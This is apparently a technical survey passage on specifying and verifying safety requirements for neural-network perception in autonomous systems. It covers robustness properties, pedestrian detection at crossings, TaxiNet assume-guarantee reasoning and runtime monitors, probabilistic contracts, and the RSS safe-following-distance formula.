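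The radius depends on the input. Katz and colleagues tried five ACAS Xu inputs. At one, the largest radius within which the network's advice stayed the same was between 0.025 and 0.05, while at another the advice stayed the same even at 0.1, the largest radius they tried. They expect people will have to set an acceptable radius for each input.

It is hard to choose a radius for images. Suppose the warehouse camera records brightness from 0 to 255 and the engineers choose a radius of 8. That covers faint noise, but not a lamp failure that darkens every pixel by 50. It also doesn't cover a worker's small step sideways, which changes some pixels by 150 because the camera now sees pale floor (brightness 200) where it saw the worker's dark jacket (brightness 50). A radius of 150 would include the step, but any radius that large also includes an image in which floor has replaced every pixel of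 the jacket. The worker has mostly disappeared from that image, so the detector's answer ought to change.

A small radius is relevant if an attacker can alter the image, since attackers look for the faint patterns that fool a network. It is a poor stand-in for changes in weather, dirt or posture. It also applies only around one image at a time. A detector that misses the crouching worker may be robust around that image because it misses the worker in all the neighbouring images too.

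Seshia and colleagues propose measuring similarity in a description of the scene instead of in pixels:

for all scenes s, s′: s ≈ s′ → f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

where R is a procedure that turns a description into an image. A worker who bends slightly lower is a small change in the description, even if thousands of pixels change a lot. However, someone has to build a realistic R and decide which scenes count as similar, and Seshia and colleagues say that much of that work remains.

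### Properties that compare several runs

Local robustness compares two runs of the same network, and many other useful properties do so too. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2023), give the example of a bank that refuses someone a loan. If the applicant's income then falls, the refusal should stand:

for all applications a, b: (b is the same as a except for a lower income) ∧ f(a) = refuse → f(b) = refuse

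This is called a 2-safety property because violating it takes two runs, whereas a single trace can violate a safety property as Alpern and Schneider define it. The bank's own records are of little use for testing it, since they will rarely contain two people who differ only in income, so a tester has to edit an application and run the network again.

The loan rule was only an illustration, but Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 properties of this type, tested each with 5,000 generated cases, and found violations of 26. For example, they trained a network to predict whether offenders will reoffend, and required that the predicted risk not fall when the number of past misdemeanours rises. The network violated this in about 620 distinct cases. Another property concerned a program that lands a simulated spacecraft. The program plays ten games from one starting position and ten from an easier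 one, and must win at least as many of the easier games as of the harder ones.

Six properties had no violations. For four of them, the network or decision tree almost never used the feature being tested, so changing it had no effect. A test report would list all four as passed, but these results don't show whether the model handles the feature sensibly.

Properties of images need care as well. Salay and Czarnecki define an invariant as a change g to the input that must leave the output alone:

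for every image x: f(g(x)) = f(x)

One proposed requirement for a pedestrian detector is that its answer stay the same when the picture's content moves one pixel to the right. No useful detector can satisfy this rule as written. If the image is 1,000 pixels wide, the pedestrian has left the picture after 1,000 moves, but the rule still requires the same answer. Applying the rule only while the pedestrian is in view would fix this, but it would require a definition of "pedestrian", which nobody could give. In practice, testers start from labelled images and keep the changes small enough that the labels stay correct.

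### Error rates and human eyesight

None of these properties limits how often the detector misses someone. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from a contract in the usual form, with an assumption A about the input and a guarantee G about the output of the learned system M:

for every input i: A(i) → G(i, M(i))

Since nobody can prove this for every image that a car might meet, Burton replaces it with a probability:

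P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

The guarantee must hold with a probability of at least AC, the acceptance criterion, among inputs that satisfy the assumption. Burton adds that a requirement may limit the number of consecutive errors, or specify that the component's stated confidence be accurate, so that about 80% of detections made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct.

The probability depends on how often each input occurs in use, and Burton points out that nobody can know this exactly for something as complex as driving. Suppose the warehouse detector finds every standing worker and misses every crouching one. If 10 of its 1,000 test images show someone crouching, its measured failure rate is 1%. In an aisle where people crouch 10% of the time, the real rate is 10%. A statistical test can show whether the sample supports the bound, but the result applies only to aisles that resemble the sample.

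The acceptance criterion also has to come from somewhere. Berry suggested human performance as a possible threshold, and Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured it. About 2,000 people looked at pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they showed a car. Some pictures were originals, and others had artificial frost, blur, noise or one of five other changes. The researchers scored each change from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1 and looked for the point at which people's answers became significantly worse. For frost, they arrived at two requirements:

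- **Keeping answers correct:** if the visual change is at most 0.84, the component must be at least as accurate as on the original images.
- **Keeping answers the same:** if the visual change is at most 0.91, the component must keep its original answer as often as it does under the very smallest changes.

Checking the second requires no labels, because it compares the component's answers with each other.

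These limits cover plainly visible frost, which makes them far more relevant to driving than a small pixel radius. None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. ResNet-50, a widely used network, was right about 99.6% of the time on the originals and 99.1% with frost. The researchers hadn't expected success, because nobody had trained the networks on such a wide range of changes.

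Both frost limits came out at 0.61 for a different set of pictures with much lower resolution, so each camera and task needs its own experiment. An experiment with more participants would also tend to set a lower limit, because it can detect a smaller drop in human performance. Drivers usually have longer than a fifth of a second to look, so they may cope with more frost than the participants did.

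Each of the properties so far has a further gap, in that a useless component could satisfy it:

| Property | Useless component that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| no "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and head-on | a network that always advises a strong left turn |
| local robustness | a detector whose signal is always off |
| a refusal stands if income falls | a program that refuses everybody |
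| a limit on the share of people missed | a detector whose signal is always on |
| no loss of accuracy under frost | a program that answers "car" to every picture |

Engineers need to specify several properties together. For a person detector, limiting both missed people and false alarms rules out a detector that always reports a person and one that never does. How strict each limit should be depends on the system around the component.

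### The pedestrian crossing

Researchers at the University of York have developed AMLAS, a method for making that connection. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) tell developers to start from the system's safety requirements, decide what the learned component must contribute to each, and translate that into requirements on the model. These must always include performance requirements, such as accuracy, and robustness requirements, which cover inputs that differ somewhat from the training data.

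Their running example is a self-driving car, "Ego", approaching a crossing. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, worked it out in more detail and gave reasons for the numbers. The requirement on the whole car is "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." From this they derived requirements on the part that detects objects:

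| Requirement on the object detector | Reason |
|---|---|
| at 50 metres, identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position | the car needs about 50 metres to stop comfortably from 60 km/h |
| miss no pedestrian in more than 1 in 5 frames | the camera takes 30 frames per second, and the next component ignores changes that last a single frame |
| place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position | they judged this a sufficient safety margin |
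| perform as required in all situations within the operating domain | the car hands over control or stops safely outside it |
| perform as required despite defined failures of other parts | lenses get scratched, for example |

The operating domain is UK roads in daylight and variable weather. "Close" means within a metre of the crossing, and the car treats anyone that close as about to cross.

Gauerhof and colleagues give their reasons for the 50-metre figure, so readers can check them. They assume that comfortable braking slows a car by 20 km/h every second. A car doing 60 km/h then stops in 3 seconds and travels 25 metres while braking. It would travel 50 metres in that time if it didn't brake. The extra 25 metres may be a useful allowance for reaction time, though they don't describe it as one. It also makes detection harder, since a pedestrian appears half as tall at 50 metres as at 25.

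Gauerhof and colleagues trained a detector on JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, and found that it missed pedestrians much more often when they appeared small in the image. Its miss rate, averaged over different settings of the trade-off with false alarms, was 29.03% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, but 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels and about 8% for those between 100 and 200, if nothing blocked the view. The team could not test the 1-in-5 requirement because they had no software for following each pedestrian from frame to frame.

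They also wrote requirements for the data, which revealed problems that an accuracy figure would not have shown. The videos came from North America and Eastern Europe, so some types of British crossing were missing. None of the videos showed fog, or pedestrians running or carrying umbrellas. Most of the pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres.

Hawkins and colleagues take the example one step further, to requirements that a developer can test on the model:

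- Every box that the model draws around a pedestrian is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.
- The model locates the feature in question to within 5 pixels in each frame.
- It identifies the presence of any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
- It performs as required in the range of lighting expected in use.
- It identifies a person whatever their pose.

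In the earlier paper, the 10% limit applied to the boxes that people draw when they label the training images, and a second requirement was that each box contain the whole pedestrian. Hawkins and colleagues apply the 10% limit to the model's output instead and leave out the second requirement, so a box around just the pedestrian's head would pass.

The 5 pixels and the 0.93 are only examples, given without a derivation. The 5 pixels seem reasonable. If an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 50 pixels high, 5 pixels are about 17 centimetres sideways, well within the 50 centimetres the car can tolerate. The 0.93 is harder to defend, because accuracy also counts frames with nobody in them. If the area is empty in 95% of frames, a model that never reports anyone has an accuracy of 0.95.

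### What is still missing

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, surveyed the research on such requirements. They accept partial specifications as workable, but say it is hard to decide when one is sufficient. They found no agreed formal definition of robustness and few practical ways to trace a model's behaviour back to the system's requirements. AMLAS, which Hawkins helped to write, doesn't explain in detail how to structure a model's requirements or how to judge whether they are good enough.

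The survey also mentions an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and their second labels matched their first only 81% of the time. Pedestrians are presumably easier to label than web pages, but an accuracy of 0.93 means little if the labels are less consistent than that.

Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, tried to supply the missing links for a car that keeps itself in the middle of its lane on a US highway. The car must stay within the safe area with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive a requirement on the car's perception, that its estimate of the sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. They then require the network that finds the lane markings to have an accuracy of at least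 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995.

They explain only briefly how they get from 143 frames to a required accuracy. They assume that the probability of failure grows exponentially from frame to frame, with a factor of 1.05, and must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 143 frames. They say this limits errors to 0.027 per frame. But if the factor applies once per frame, the probability grows about 1,070-fold and would have to start below 6 × 10⁻¹³. They leave the full derivation to a later paper, so they may be using the factor in some other way. An error rate of 0.027 would mean an accuracy of 0.973. They then lower this to 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They cite other safeguards in the car and the results of validation, but give no calculation.

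So one step in the reasoning from the hazard to the network is weak, but readers can see which one. Shahbeigi and colleagues also treat robustness differently from AMLAS. They divide the operating domain into parts, such as sunshine and rain, and attach the performance requirements to each part instead of writing separate robustness requirements. This division would prevent good results in sunshine from hiding poor ones in rain. They leave to future work how confident one can be in each requirement, what the data must contain, and how to turn the case study into a general method.

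### Are these just the properties that are easy to write?

Engineers may simply specify whatever they have a formula for. The ACAS Xu networks provably avoid one piece of bad advice in the last second before a collision, and the pixel radius used to define robustness doesn't correspond to any particular accident. Seshia and colleagues accept much of this criticism for robustness. They argue that robustness isn't enough by itself, because some misclassifications matter more than others, and that researchers need to connect it to what the whole system does.

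Hawkins and colleagues would trace each requirement to a hazard. They insist that requirements relate to outputs that the system's safety assessment has identified as safety-related, "not just generic performance measures". For instance, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30, but both errors count equally in a plain error rate. Hu and colleagues chose frost and blur on a similar principle. They started from a published checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision and kept only the image changes that could lead to a hazard.

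This is a good but partial reply. Tracing removes properties that don't matter and gives people a reason to argue about a number such as 50 metres. But, as with the dressing robot, it does nothing about hazards missing from the list.

A requirement that addresses the hazard directly can also be hard to state precisely. "Identify a person whatever their pose" covers the crouching worker, but "person" and "pose" have no formal definition, so engineers can only test the requirement on labelled images. Local robustness has an exact formula that a program can sometimes prove, but it would not have helped the worker. ACAS Xu largely avoids this problem because its inputs are already distances, angles and speeds. For a camera, one option is to work backwards from a model of the whole system and compute which detector errors the system can tolerate.

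## Can the requirement on a neural network be derived from the requirement on the whole system?

Researchers have done this calculation for TaxiNet, a camera-based network that Boeing developed for an experimental system for taxiing aircraft. The network estimates how many metres the aircraft is from the centreline and how many degrees its heading is off. A conventional controller uses the two estimates to steer.

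Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, started from two requirements on the aircraft, which their industrial partner supplied. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, because beyond that it leaves the taxiway. It must also stay within 35 degrees of the centreline's direction, because it would be hard to steer back from a larger angle. As a formula:

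G (|distance| ≤ 8 ∧ |angle| ≤ 35)

The network's test scores don't show whether the aircraft will meet these requirements. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, reports that the network's average error on 11,108 images was 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees. Whether errors of that size matter depends on when they occur and how the controller responds.

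### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Păsăreanu and colleagues split the system into M₁, the controller and the aircraft's movement, and M₂, the camera and the network. Engineers know how to model M₁, but nobody has a precise model of M₂, because such a model would have to cover every image that light and weather can produce.

Assume-guarantee reasoning makes it possible to study the parts separately. The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies the assumption A, the system also has the property P. The basic rule is

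⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ together imply ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

where M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two parts running together and "true" means that nothing is assumed. The warehouse argument had the same form, with the detection assumption as A. There, an engineer simply wrote A down, whereas Păsăreanu and colleagues compute it.

Many assumptions would do. "Every estimate is exactly right" would keep the aircraft safe, for example, but no network could satisfy it. They therefore look for the weakest assumption, which rules out only what is dangerous. It is the A for which, whatever M₂ is,

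M₂ ⊨ A if and only if M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊨ P

### Working backwards from the errors

The model of M₁ is a finite transition system, which is a list of states and the steps between them. In the coarsest version, the taxiway has three strips (left, middle and right), and the aircraft points left, straight or right. The middle strip extends 2.7 metres to each side of the centreline, and "straight" covers about 11.7 degrees to each side. The controller receives an estimate in the same terms and gives one of three commands:

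| Estimated strip and direction | Command |
|---|---|
| middle, straight; left strip, pointing right; right strip, pointing left | go straight |
| left strip, straight; left strip, pointing left; middle, pointing left | turn right |
| right strip, straight; right strip, pointing right; middle, pointing right | turn left |

An aircraft that points right and goes straight ahead moves one strip to the right. If it turns left instead, it stays in its strip and ends up pointing straight. An aircraft that points straight and turns right moves one strip to the right and ends up pointing right. The same rules apply with left and right swapped. The aircraft reaches an error state if it moves beyond an outer strip or turns further in the direction it already points.

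With perfect estimates, a checking program found no way to reach an error state, so the controller itself was sound. Păsăreanu and colleagues then let the estimates take any value at all and computed the assumption in five steps:

1. Combine M₁ with the requirements, so that every violating run ends in an error state, and hide the steps that don't appear in the assumption, such as the controller's commands.
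2. Propagate errors backwards. If a hidden step or a movement of the aircraft leads from a state to an error, that state also counts as an error, because no estimate can prevent what follows. Errors do not spread back across an estimate, since the network could have given a different one.
3. Merge runs that look the same. If a sequence of estimates leads to an error in even one run, the whole sequence counts as an error.
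4. Allow everything after a sequence that can never occur in the model.
5. Delete the error states. The remaining transition system is the weakest assumption.

The result has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of M₁, and describes every sequence of estimates that keeps the aircraft safe. Its states match the 7 combinations of strip and direction that an aircraft can reach safely when it starts in the middle strip, pointing straight. The other two combinations never occur. For instance, an aircraft pointing right must have just moved right, so it can't be in the left strip.

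The assumption stays small on finer grids. With 101 strips, each about 16 centimetres wide, the model has 92,709 states and the assumption has 301. The calculation took 82 seconds on a laptop. In all the published results, the number of states in the assumption is three times the number of strips, minus two.

### A rule that allows wrong estimates

The 7-state assumption concerns sequences of estimates, but most test sets consist of separate labelled images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a second assumption that also includes the aircraft's true position, and extracted local rules from it, each listing the acceptable estimates for a single image.

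Consider an aircraft in the right strip, pointing right. If it goes straight, it leaves the taxiway, and if it turns right, it exceeds 35 degrees. Only a left turn is safe, and three of the nine possible estimates produce one. The rule is therefore

true state = (right strip, pointing right) → estimate ∈ {(right strip, pointing right), (right strip, straight), (middle, pointing right)}

Two of the three acceptable estimates are wrong. An aircraft 7.9 metres to the right may even receive the estimate "on the centreline, pointing 12 degrees right", because the controller would still turn left. The same reasoning gives a rule for each of the other states:

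| True strip and direction | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| right strip, pointing right | left | 3 |
| left strip, pointing left | right | 3 |
| right strip, straight | left, straight | 6 |
| left strip, straight | right, straight | 6 |
| middle, pointing right | left, straight | 6 |
| middle, pointing left | right, straight | 6 |
| middle, straight | any | 9 |

The error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated from the 11,108 images show how much this tolerance matters. When the aircraft is in the right strip, TaxiNet places it there 60.2% of the time and otherwise in the middle. When the aircraft points right, TaxiNet classifies its heading correctly 51.6% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, as Păsăreanu and colleagues assume, both estimates are right only 31% of the time when the aircraft is in the right strip and pointing right,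 but the controller still gets an acceptable estimate 74% of the time. In the mirror-image state on the left, it gets an acceptable estimate about 97% of the time.

These local rules are partial specifications with a stated reason for each forbidden answer, unlike the accuracy of 0.93 in the pedestrian example. A network that satisfies all of them also satisfies the full assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner uses the rules to help work out requirements for the network. They also suggest training networks to satisfy the rules rather than match the exact position, but leave testing this to future work.

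### A monitor that stops the aircraft

Checking the 7-state assumption requires only the network's estimates, so a monitor can do it while the aircraft is moving. If an estimate breaks the assumption, the monitor stops the aircraft before the controller can act on that estimate. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a model checker, a program that explores every possible run of a model, to confirm that the aircraft never violates either requirement when the monitor is in place.

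They then calculated how often the monitor would intervene for two versions of the network. For both, the probability of breaking the assumption approached 1 as the run got longer, but much more slowly for the more accurate network.

This happens to any network that keeps having some chance of a dangerous error. Suppose that, from every state, the probability of breaking the assumption within the next m estimates is at least q. The probability of getting through n estimates is then at most

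(1 − q)^⌊n/m⌋

where ⌊n/m⌋ is the number of complete blocks of m estimates. This shrinks towards 0 as n grows, however small q is. With the error rates published for the three-strip model, the probability of a stop works out at about 8% after two estimates, 22% after four and 32% after six.

For a better network, the limit matters less than the length of a real journey. If the network makes one dangerous error per 100,000 estimates and gives one estimate per second, the monitor would stop the aircraft during about 0.6% of ten-minute journeys but 58% of day-long runs.

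All of these stops would be necessary in the model, because the assumption rules out only estimates that lead to an error. But an aircraft that keeps stopping violates the liveness requirement that it eventually reach the runway. The model also ends the run as soon as the monitor intervenes, so it leaves out braking distance, which could matter a lot for an aircraft already near the edge. An aircraft can at least stop on a taxiway, which it couldn't do in flight.

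### What the guarantee depends on

The monitor can protect the aircraft without measuring its true position because, in the model, the starting point and the commands completely determine where the aircraft is. The seven states of the assumption track the position from this information.

A real aircraft can deviate from the calculated behavior. For example, a gust could push it into the right strip, pointing right, while the network keeps outputting "middle, straight". The monitor would then remain in its first state, where that estimate is acceptable, and the aircraft would continue straight ahead off the taxiway.

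For the same reason, a network that outputs "middle, straight" for every image satisfies the 7-state assumption. In the model, the aircraft goes straight ahead forever. A tester could use the local rules to detect this network by showing it an image taken from the right strip with the aircraft pointing right, because the rules forbid that output there.

The grid also distorts the aircraft's movement. An aircraft at 35 degrees drifts sideways nearly three times as fast as one at 12 degrees, but in the model both move one strip per step. Near the boundaries, the rules can be too strict. If the aircraft is 2.8 metres to the right at 12 degrees, an estimate of 2.6 metres and 11 degrees counts as "middle, straight" and breaks the rule, although it is almost correct. Păsăreanu and colleagues don't prove that their model covers every movement of a real aircraft, and the companion study leaves validation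 of its similar model to future work.

The second half of the assume-guarantee rule, ⟨true, M₂, A⟩, remains unproven, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove for the camera and network. The measured error rates suggest that it is false for TaxiNet, since otherwise the monitor would never need to intervene. The method derives a requirement on the network from the requirement on the aircraft, but TaxiNet doesn't meet it.

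### Calculating with error rates

*Closed-loop Analysis* replaces the camera and network with a table of error rates, so that a program can calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. This probability measures how dangerous the network's failures are, which an assumption that the network either satisfies or breaks cannot do. The calculation requires the test images to be representative and conditions to stay the same.

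Lighting shows how much this matters. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading category correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. Over 40 steps, starting in the middle and pointing straight at least 90% of the time, the highest probability of an error was:

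| Images used | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| bright only | 3.0% |
| dark only | 55.1% |
| both pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure would mislead anyone planning to taxi only by day or only at dusk.

The choice of grid also seems to matter. Watson and colleagues use five strips. In the three-strip model, the published error rates imply a probability of more than 90% over the same number of steps. This difference may be partly because Watson and colleagues count position and heading errors jointly, but the narrower strips also give the aircraft more chances to recover before it reaches the edge.

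A new airport could have different lighting again. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) give each error rate a range instead of a single value and calculate the highest probability of failure within those ranges. They then collect runs in the new environment and estimate how likely it is that its error rates fall inside the old ranges. This gives a two-level guarantee that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. If the new environment is very different, the confidence drops, and engineers can see that they should not rely on the old result. Peper and colleagues tested this on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill, so it is not yet known how well it works for a system as complex as TaxiNet.

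### Replacing only the camera

One can also keep the network and replace the camera with a program that generates images. A verifier can then examine the network's response to every image the program could produce. Researchers have verified a small taxiing system this way, with a network that reads images of 8 by 16 pixels, whereas TaxiNet's images are 360 by 200 pixels, in colour.

The most recent results concern a car that must brake before it hits a stationary obstacle. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) divided starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. The work took 1,043 hours of graphics-processor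 time.

More than a third of the cells fail, but in nearly a third of the starting conditions no controller could stop the car in time, because full braking in the model slows it by 7.93 metres per second every second. Only a small part of the failures can therefore be due to the network or the controller.

This approach proves something about an actual network, which the TaxiNet assumption does not. But the proof covers only generated images, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their image generator to the camera it replaces. Modelling the camera is still difficult, though engineers can now compare generated images with recorded ones.

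### Contracts with probabilities

*ScenicProver*, a tool that Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) developed, lets engineers combine different kinds of evidence. Each component has a contract, and each contract has a lower bound on the probability that it holds, along with a level of confidence in that bound. The evidence can be a formal proof, a set of simulated tests or an assumption that the user enters by hand. If two contracts must both hold, with bounds p₁ and p₂, the combined bound is

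p₁ + p₂ − 1

For example, 0.99 and 0.96 give 0.95. This is valid even if the failures are related, although the tool assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent.

The main example is a car that must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera system that uses a neural network, and takes the median of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so when there is no rain or snow. The median of three numbers always lies between any two of them, so if the radar and laser are both accurate enough, the median is too, whatever the camera system reports. Under those conditions, the car's safety places no requirement on the network.

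These conditions hold in 35% of the simulated scenes, so all the testing can go into the other 65%. If the contract on the distance estimate holds with probability at least p in the tested scenes, the bound over all scenes is

0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × p

After eight hours of testing, the bound for the whole car was 94.59% when Vin and colleagues used the makers' guarantees and 91.55% when they didn't, both with 99.8% confidence. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in the wind, the bounds were 99.81% with the guarantees and 99.61% without them. About 3,600 tests without a failure would give the higher drone bound, and about 1,800 would give the lower one. The gain for the drone therefore probably comes from counting the proved scenes as passes without spending time testing them, which is legitimate if the proof's assumptions are true.

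Unlike the TaxiNet method, ScenicProver can give a numerical bound for a system whose learned component sometimes fails. But engineers have to write the contracts themselves, and the bounds apply only to the simulated system. Neither example tests a real network. The car's "camera system", for instance, is the true distance plus a little random noise. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, from October 2026, still describes combining local guarantees into assurance for a whole system as "the central challenge".

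The sensor guarantees are also assumptions that Vin and colleagues entered by hand. If the laser sometimes misreads the distance in clear air, the proof no longer covers the 35% of scenes that nobody tested, and further testing of the other 65% would not reveal the problem.

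## Which assumptions and numerical bounds must be stated, and how are they chosen?

A proof about a simulated car applies to a real one only if many conditions hold, including that the laser is accurate in clear air. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) define how such conditions connect a proof to the real world and tally which ones researchers state.

### From the model to the real system

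Their definition uses four letters. The real system is w, and e is the conditions in which it runs, such as weather and traffic. The model that engineers analyse is m, and x is whatever they prepared in advance, such as training data. A proof establishes a property Ĝ of the model, but people want the corresponding property G of the real system. The assumption A connects the two:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ ((w, e, m, x) ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

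In words, if the model has the property and the assumption is true, the real system has the property. For TaxiNet, m is the grid of strips and headings, x includes the labelled images, w is the aircraft, and e is the light and wind at the airport. The proof that the monitored aircraft never leaves the taxiway applies to the real aircraft only if that aircraft moves as the grid predicts.

Zave and Jackson's domain assumptions were facts about the world alone. Here, A can also relate the world to the model or the data. Li and colleagues give the example of "no distribution shift", which means that the system's observations in use follow the same distribution as its training and calibration data.

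If A is false, the real system may still be safe, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so.

Li and colleagues require an assumption to be satisfiable and falsifiable. They left statements such as "The environment behaves reasonably" out of their count because no observation could show them to be false. "No person approaches the robot faster than 3 metres per second" is falsifiable, since one measurement of a person running towards the robot could refute it.

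### What has to be stated

Li and colleagues read 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and run-time checking of systems in which software controls physical equipment. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, making 637 label assignments in total. The table below groups the labels and gives an invented example of each for the warehouse robot.

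| What the assumption is about | Share of labels | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| how the model simplifies the system, and where it is valid | 49.8% | the braking model is accurate for loads up to 50 kilograms |
| physics, limits of motors and brakes, timing | 12.7% | the wheels slow down within 0.5 seconds of a command |
| fixed tools and prior information, such as simulators and maps | 10.0% | the map shows every shelf |
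| sensing and perception | 8.5% | the signal is on whenever a person is within 4 metres |
| surroundings and other agents | 7.1% | the gap to a person shrinks by at most 3 metres per second |
| starting states | 6.0% | every run starts with nobody within 4 metres |
| properties of neural networks | 4.0% | a slightly darker image barely changes the detector's score |
| faults and human behaviour | 1.9% | the camera and the brakes never fail in the same run |

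For any learned component, engineers need to state the assumption that operating data matches training data, even though this assumption has no label of its own. For the warehouse detector, it could be "people crouch in at most 1% of images, as in the test set", which someone could check by counting those images.

An assumption about sensing can limit how many errors occur close together. Li and colleagues cite a safety proof that allows at most k missing measurements in every window of m. With m = 10 and k = 3, the warehouse detector could miss three images in a row, but not all 100 in which the worker crouched. Those three images take 0.3 seconds, during which the gap can shrink by another 0.9 metres. The original argument had only 0.2 metres to spare, so the detector would have to detect people from further away.

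Li and colleagues also found that many safety guarantees hold only when the system starts in a declared set of states. They ask researchers to state this limit, report the size of the set and test how much the result depends on it.

### What researchers rarely state

Perception and neural networks get much less attention than their importance suggests. Li and colleagues found that assumptions about perception made up a smaller share of the support for safety than for feasibility (whether a solution exists at all) or performance. They had expected these assumptions to support safety guarantees in particular, because a missed obstacle can cause an accident.

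Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rarer still. Papers usually treated a network as just another smooth function. Where they did state something specific, it was typically a property that engineers can impose during training, such as a Lipschitz bound:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

A Lipschitz bound limits the change in the output to L times the change in the input. Like local robustness, it restricts how much the network's outputs differ from each other but does not require them to be correct, so a detector whose signal is always off satisfies it with L = 0.

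These percentages describe what researchers publish, and companies may record more in internal documents. The survey also left out work on human interaction, scheduling and security, which partly explains the low figures for people and timing. Li and colleagues warn that they may have classified some assumptions about perception under their broad label for simplifications. Even if the true share of perception assumptions were twice as high, it would still be small for systems that depend so heavily on cameras.

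Li and colleagues also recommend showing how a guarantee changes when an assumption becomes stricter or looser. This is easiest when each assumption appears as a symbol in a formula, as in a well-known rule for how closely one car may follow another.

### A safe following distance

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars around it from steering into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, observe that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the parking lot. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, provided that other road users behave within stated limits. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

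One of its rules is not to hit someone from behind. Suppose that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind needs some time to react, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that time. The calculation uses these quantities:

- **v_r and v_f** are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- **ρ** is the rear car's reaction time.
- **a** is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during the reaction time.
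- **b_rear** is the least braking that the rear car applies afterwards.
- **b_front** is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

During the reaction time, the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v stops after v²/(2b), so the rear car then needs another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_rear). Meanwhile the front car travels v_f²/(2·b_front) before it stops. The rear car must stop before it reaches that point, so the smallest safe gap is

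d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_rear) − v_f² / (2·b_front)

or zero if this is negative.

The formula compares only the cars' stopping positions, although they could collide before stopping. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that b_rear is smaller than b_front. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car then slows faster, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end.

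That assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds and the greatest acceleration is 2 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car gets almost 2 metres closer before it slows to the front car's speed, so it would hit a car that started 1 metre ahead.

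In the usual case, where the front car may brake harder, the chosen numbers make a large difference. With the same speeds, reaction time and acceleration, front braking of 8 m/s² and rear braking of 4 m/s², the four terms are

15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3 ≈ 79 metres

Raising the rear car's braking to 6 m/s² reduces the third term to 80.1 and the gap to 39 metres. The next table adds two other assumptions about the front car.

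| Least braking by the rear car | Front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | Front car could stop instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 79 m | 90 m | 135 m |
| 6 m/s² | 39 m | 50 m | 95 m |

### From a distance to a guarantee

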